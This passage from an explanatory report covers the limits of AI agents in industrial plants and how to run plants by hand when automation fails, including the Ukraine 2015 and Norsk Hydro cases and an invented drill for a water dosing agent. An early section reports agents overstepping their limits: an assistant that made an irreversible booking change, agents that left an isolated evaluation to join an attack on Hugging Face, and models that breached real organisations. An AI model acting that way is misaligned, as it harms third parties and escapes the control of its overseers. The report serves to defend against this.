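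Agents have also run production equipment. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), 88% of the process sequences that agents generated ran successfully on a modular production system and achieved their objectives. For a plant, the consequences of the other 12% matter more than the success rate. A sequence that the controller rejects wastes a few minutes, but one that stops halfway could leave a valve open.

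Wang and colleagues tested their checks for agents that modify engineering designs and report no hazardous changes out of 29. They warn that this result shows conformity with a fixed set of rules and is not a probability of safe operation. The checks also distinguish a tool's success message from the actual result, since an agent can save a drawing without changing the intended dimension.

Instructing an agent to stay within its task does not reliably limit it either. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, a change it could not undo. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, reports that about 700 OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated cyber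 evaluation joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A plant therefore needs limits that hold even when an agent ignores or misunderstands its instructions.

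### The case for agents and the limits their advocates set

The pumping company's engineer can't watch six stations, read years of work orders and arrange every repair herself. Patel and colleagues argue that maintenance staff struggle to combine sensor readings, failure records and manuals in time to act on them, and that agents could handle the whole process, from detecting an anomaly to scheduling the work. In their benchmark, GPT-4.1 averaged two to four minutes per task. At that speed, an agent could investigate a vibrating pump overnight and have a repair plan ready by morning.

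A small company may not need the largest model for this. In Joo and Kim's tests on recorded data, a 9-billion-parameter model given a description of the plant scored higher than a model with about 750 billion parameters without one. A model that small is much easier to run on site, which would keep plant data off a supplier's servers. But the small model was not included in the live runs, so this result supports using it to read and diagnose, not to change settings.

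Researchers who want agents to act on a process also propose firm limits. Joo and Kim conclude that an agent should change industrial equipment only through a safety layer independent of the agent. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes agents that propose corrections after a fault and test them in a simulation of the plant. Another agent then approves the plan or sends it back for revision. If the agents don't find a safe plan in time, the safety system takes over. ASD recommends giving cyber defence agents more autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

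The pumping company could start with an agent that reads records and drafts work orders. If its drafts prove reliable over several months, the company could let it order cheap parts and book crews, with the engineer confirming any job that takes a pump out of service. The agent saves time mainly on searching and paperwork. Letting it change tank limits would add little, because a limit might need changing only a few times a year and the engineer can do that herself in a minute.

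## Running a plant by hand when automation fails

The pumping company can switch off its agent in a second, but it then needs staff with the skills and equipment to do the agent's work. Cyber attacks on Ukrainian power distributors in 2015 and on the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in 2019 forced companies to work by hand on a large scale. Neither attack involved AI, but they show what manual operation requires.

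### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers logged in to the control systems of three regional power distribution companies in Ukraine, using the companies' own remote-access tools, and opened breakers at substations. They hit the three companies within 30 minutes of each other, and about 225,000 customers lost power. A US government team later interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations, and the industrial cyber emergency team ICS-CERT published the findings in *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016).

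The attackers also tried to prevent recovery. They wiped computers, corrupted devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, and scheduled the servers' backup power supplies to disconnect. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) reports that a flood of fake calls also kept customers from reporting outages by phone.

Control-room operators could no longer rely on their screens to close the breakers, so crews drove to the substations and closed them by hand. Kim Zetter's *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* (2016) reports that power returned within one to six hours. More than two months after the attack, however, the control centres were still not fully operational, and workers had to control some breakers on site.

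The companies could do this because their breakers had local controls and their crews knew how to use them. According to Zetter, experts thought a similar attack might have a worse outcome in the United States, where many grid control systems have no manual backup. Published accounts describe the attack in far more detail than the crews' work, so a company can learn little from them about how many people it would need to work by hand.

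### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

On 19 March 2019, ransomware encrypted files across Norsk Hydro, which had about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. The company isolated its plants from one another and switched to manual operation where it could. The BBC's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* (2019) reports that the attack hit 22,000 computers at 170 sites. Staff worked with pen and paper. Some long-retired workers came back to help run production lines by hand, but many other lines had to stop.

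The company's public updates show how unevenly manual operation worked.

| Part of the company | Output after the attack |
|---|---|
| Aluminium smelters, alumina and power production | Close to normal, with more manual work at the smelters |
| Extruded Solutions, which presses aluminium into shaped profiles | About half of normal in the first days, 70–80% after a week |
| Building Systems, a unit of Extruded Solutions | Almost at a standstill after a week |

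The difference probably comes from how much information workers need to make each product. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, while an extrusion plant makes many different profiles to order, and its workers need to know the shape, alloy, length and delivery date of each one. Without those details, a worker who can run the press by hand may still not know what to make.

Norsk Hydro estimated that the first full week cost it 300–350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly in Extruded Solutions, and it postponed its first-quarter results from April to June. A company that uses AI to plan production or maintenance would face the same problem if it lost the plan along with the AI. Printing the next few days' orders each evening would be a cheap precaution.

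### What the guidance asks for and leaves open

CISA and its partners want companies to have a way to return to conventional or manual control, and to list their AI components and everything that relies on them. Listing what relies on the AI is important because staff may not know, for example, that a purchasing system takes its forecasts from the model they are about to switch off.

The agencies want incident response plans to cover both failures of an AI system and attacks on it, but they don't give a sample plan. Part of the plan for the invented town that bought a dosing agent might look like this.

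| Failure | How staff notice | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | The PLC receives no signal for two minutes | The PLC switches to a fixed dose and staff take over |
| The agent chooses poor doses within its limits | The filtered water gets worse | The operator switches the agent off and doses by hand |
| Someone tampers with the agent | Its version or limits differ from the approved record | Staff disconnect its computer, keep the logs and check the PLC before trusting the displays |
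| The supplier's service is unreachable | The agent reports a login or licence error | Staff dose by hand unless earlier tests showed that the agent works offline |

If an intruder has tampered with the agent, the usual remedy of restarting it could destroy evidence or let the intruder back in. The operator should therefore know whom to call before anyone restarts it.

The agencies also tell companies to establish a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so they know when to restore a system from a backup. For a PLC, the known good state is a tested copy of its program and settings. It is harder to define for an agent that keeps learning. If a dirty sensor has fed the agent false readings for three weeks, last night's backup includes what the agent learned from them. The town could keep a copy from each date an engineer approved the agent, but an old copy trained while the river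 was frozen may perform badly during the spring thaw.

The agencies don't say how long manual operation must last. An operator can probably manage a few hours with a colleague's help, but longer periods require a rota. Keeping one extra person at the plant around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting cover for holidays and illness. That would be almost half of the invented town's nine waterworks employees. At the Yokkaichi chemical plant, where staff used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, they would have to make about 8,640 manual adjustments during three months without the AI.

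The guidance also sets no interval for rehearsals and doesn't address processes that have no manual mode. A process may move too fast for a person, as in the tank that overflowed before the operator could respond, or its valves may accept only electronic commands. The company can then keep a conventional controller on separate equipment, which the guidance accepts as a fallback, or shut the process down and supply customers from storage. If it relies on storage, it must finish repairs before the supply runs out. A replacement controller that takes two days to arrive is too late if the tank holds 12 hours of water. If neither option works, the company should not give the AI control of that process.

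### Whether people keep skills they rarely use

CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in automated process plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Operators who once ran a plant by hand can draw on that experience when they take over, but later generations may never have had it. Her paper argues from earlier research and does not measure the loss of skill. The better measurements come from aviation.

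In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, using only basic instrument readings. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience. Plant managers therefore can't assume that their most senior operator is the best person to take over.

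In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation the pilots could use. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning held up fairly well, even with little practice. They had more trouble working out where they were without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. With so few pilots, the study could have missed a moderate decline in hand control, so it doesn't refute the larger study.

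The closest evidence on AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Across 1,443 examinations performed without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so changes in patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the drop.

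These numbers don't carry over directly to a control room. A pilot landing by hand has seconds to correct an error, while a water plant operator often has an hour and can consult a written procedure. But airlines regularly test pilots in simulators, and many small utilities have no simulator at all. The difficulties in the Boeing study probably transfer best, because running a plant by hand is largely a matter of working out what is happening and choosing a response. Practice should therefore include choosing the dose or the valve position, since switching the controls to manual and back is too easy a test.

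CISA and its partners say human oversight helps maintain training, but an operator who approves an AI's choices all day gets little practice in making them. The operator could choose a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation and then compare the two. A plant could also run by hand for one shift a month and count the savings lost on that shift as a running cost of the AI.

### Weeks or months without outside connections

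The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (October 2025), which predates the AI guidance, asks Australian infrastructure companies to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. CISA launched its own version on 5 May 2026, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes its goal of safe isolated operation "for weeks to months". CISA tells companies to assume that, in a conflict, internet, telecommunications and supplier connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to the OT network. It also recommends practising the switch to manual operation in case isolation fails.

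On 28 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), CISA, the FBI and international partners published more detailed advice on isolation (CISA, 2026). ASD's *CI Fortify* (2026) asks companies to plan for "an extended period" but gives no number. It warns that isolation will trigger manual processes and interrupt communication between systems. A company that needs a planning figure could use the three-month figure from 2025.

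The July advice tells companies to map their connections to cloud services, including private clouds, though it does not mention AI. It illustrates a gradual isolation plan with a fictional electricity company.

1. Remote workers lose access to the OT network.
2. Staff on site lose remote access to it as well.
3. The company cuts all connections between OT and other networks.
4. It cuts the less important connections between its own OT systems and those of other companies.
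5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

A supplier who maintains an AI system remotely would probably lose access at the first step, and a cloud-hosted AI system would stop working by the third. Because the plan lets a company cut connections as the threat grows, the company might have to switch to its fallback before any attack, while the AI still works properly. The fallback plan for each cloud AI system should therefore include the conditions that trigger isolation. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* likewise tells companies to plan for losing cloud-hosted tools, remote monitoring and supplier support all at once.

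The effect of losing an AI system depends on what it does. If a company loses a cloud model that predicts generator failures, it can return to fixed alarms and more frequent inspections, but it needs enough technicians to do them, and in a crisis many companies will want the same contractors. Losing a cloud system that controls a process is more serious, because the local fallback would have to run the process for three months, including under conditions that a short test never covers.

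The Australian Signals Directorate says data diodes may allow some data to keep flowing during isolation, so a cloud model might still receive readings over a push-based link. But the model's advice would have to come back some other way, such as a phone call, and CISA expects telecommunications to be unreliable too.

Running the AI on site helps only if everything it needs is also on site. The July advice lists common hidden dependencies, including shared servers, login services and clocks that synchronise over the internet. An AI system may also need to check its licence online. The company can find these dependencies by disconnecting the site for a day, although that test could miss a licence that renews monthly and would not fail until three weeks later. During long isolation, the model gets no updates from its supplier unless someone brings them in on a USB stick, which may carry malicious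 software.

For companies that can't isolate completely because they depend on internet-facing services or widely scattered sites, the advice is to strengthen the boundary of the OT network and be able to rebuild systems quickly. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, objects more broadly in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) that some old systems cannot be isolated without serious operational problems, and that much official guidance ignores this. His objection is a good reason not to add a new cloud dependency to a plant that can still run without one.

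### How many companies could keep going by hand

A survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, suggests that few companies are ready. Only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The IT Nerd reports that the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition cited the survey in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, which calls for resilience to become a central aim of US policy on AI security.

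The IT Nerd doesn't give the survey's year, sample size or exact question. The figure does not come from the 2025 edition of SANS's main industrial survey, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), which is based on 330 responses. The most likely source is the 2026 edition, which SANS scheduled for presentation on 10 November 2026, a week before the coalition's report. The event announcement, *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (SANS Institute, 2026), contains no results.

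Even if the figure is accurate, "fully sustain" is a demanding standard. Norsk Hydro's extrusion business would have failed it despite making 70–80% of its normal output after a week. The other 85% may therefore include companies that could keep most of their service going, as well as respondents who didn't know. If the 2026 survey had about as many respondents as the 2025 one, random error alone would be about four percentage points either way. The respondents' jobs are a larger problem, because the four most common roles in 2025 were all in security, and a security analyst may not know how long operators could run a plant by hand.

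An older survey, conducted by SANS Institute in 2023, looks much more encouraging: 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan to run engineering systems in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. The two figures don't show that readiness fell between the surveys, because a company can rehearse a reduced service for an afternoon without being able to sustain full service for three days.

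The 2025 survey asked about testing more directly, and Christopher found that 33% of respondents tested or simulated the recovery of OT systems and 31% had playbooks for individual sites. About 16% never formally tested their resilience plans. Organisations that rated themselves fully prepared were more likely to include field technicians in exercises, though the report gives inconsistent figures, 66% more likely in one place and seven times in another. Still, the Ukrainian companies relied on field crews, so an exercise without such crews leaves out much of the work.

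### Example: a fallback drill for a dosing agent

The following drill is an invented example for the town whose AI agent sets the coagulant dose, and a real plant would have to set its own times and limits. The drill lasts 24 hours, so it includes at least two shift changes. The town runs it twice a year, once during the spring thaw, when choosing a dose is hardest. It rotates the roles so that every control-room operator doses by hand at least once a year.

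The drill starts when the plant supervisor announces that the agent has failed and that the internet and the supplier are unavailable. In a real incident, staff would start the same procedure if the agent sent no signal for two minutes, if it stayed at one of its dose limits for 30 minutes, if the filtered water crossed a warning level, or if the town isolated its OT network.

During the drill, the control-room operator runs the process and decides the doses. A second operator works at the pump and in the laboratory. The supervisor can stop the drill at any time. The IT manager disconnects the agent's computer and checks what else stops working. An observer from the neighbouring utility records the times and doesn't help.

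**Steps and time limits.**

| Time limit | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Control-room operator | Switches the agent off and sets the starting dose from a printed card that lists doses by season and cloudiness of the river |
| 10 minutes | Second operator | Measures how much coagulant the pump actually delivers in one minute and compares it with the setting |
| 15 minutes | IT manager | Disconnects the agent's computer, saves its logs and confirms that the PLC and displays still work |
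| 1 hour | Second operator | Does a jar test, which means adding different doses to beakers of river water and seeing which clears best |
| 75 minutes | Control-room operator | Sets a new dose from the jar test and writes down the reason |
| 4½ hours | Both operators | Check the filtered water, since a change in dose took about three hours to show its full effect on the pilot plant |
| Every 2 hours until the end | Operator on shift | Records the river water, dose and filtered water on paper, and adjusts the dose if necessary |

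The supervisor ends the drill and restores the agent if the filtered water reaches the warning level, which is stricter than the legal limit. In a real failure, staff would stop the affected filter line and supply the town from its storage tank while they corrected the dose.

The town passes if staff meet every time limit, the water stays within the warning level, and each new shift can continue from the paper records alone. The supervisor can use the results of a one-day drill to estimate what three months of manual operation would require, though the drill can't prove that the town could manage it. If each two-hourly check takes 20 minutes, manual dosing needs four hours of work a day, or 360 hours over 90 days, which is nine 40-hour weeks for one person. The supervisor can then work out who would do it and how much coagulant the plant should store.

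**Return to service.** After a real failure, the agent stays off until staff have found the cause. The IT manager compares its version and settings with the approved paper record and restores the approved version if they differ. For the next 24 hours, the agent only recommends doses while the operators continue to set them. If its recommendations stay within 10% of the doses that work, the supervisor signs the approval and the operator switches the agent on during a weekday shift, when the whole team is there. The operator watches the filtered water for at least three hours before leaving the agent running. After a drill, the town can skip the search for a cause but should follow every other step, because staff need to practise the return too.
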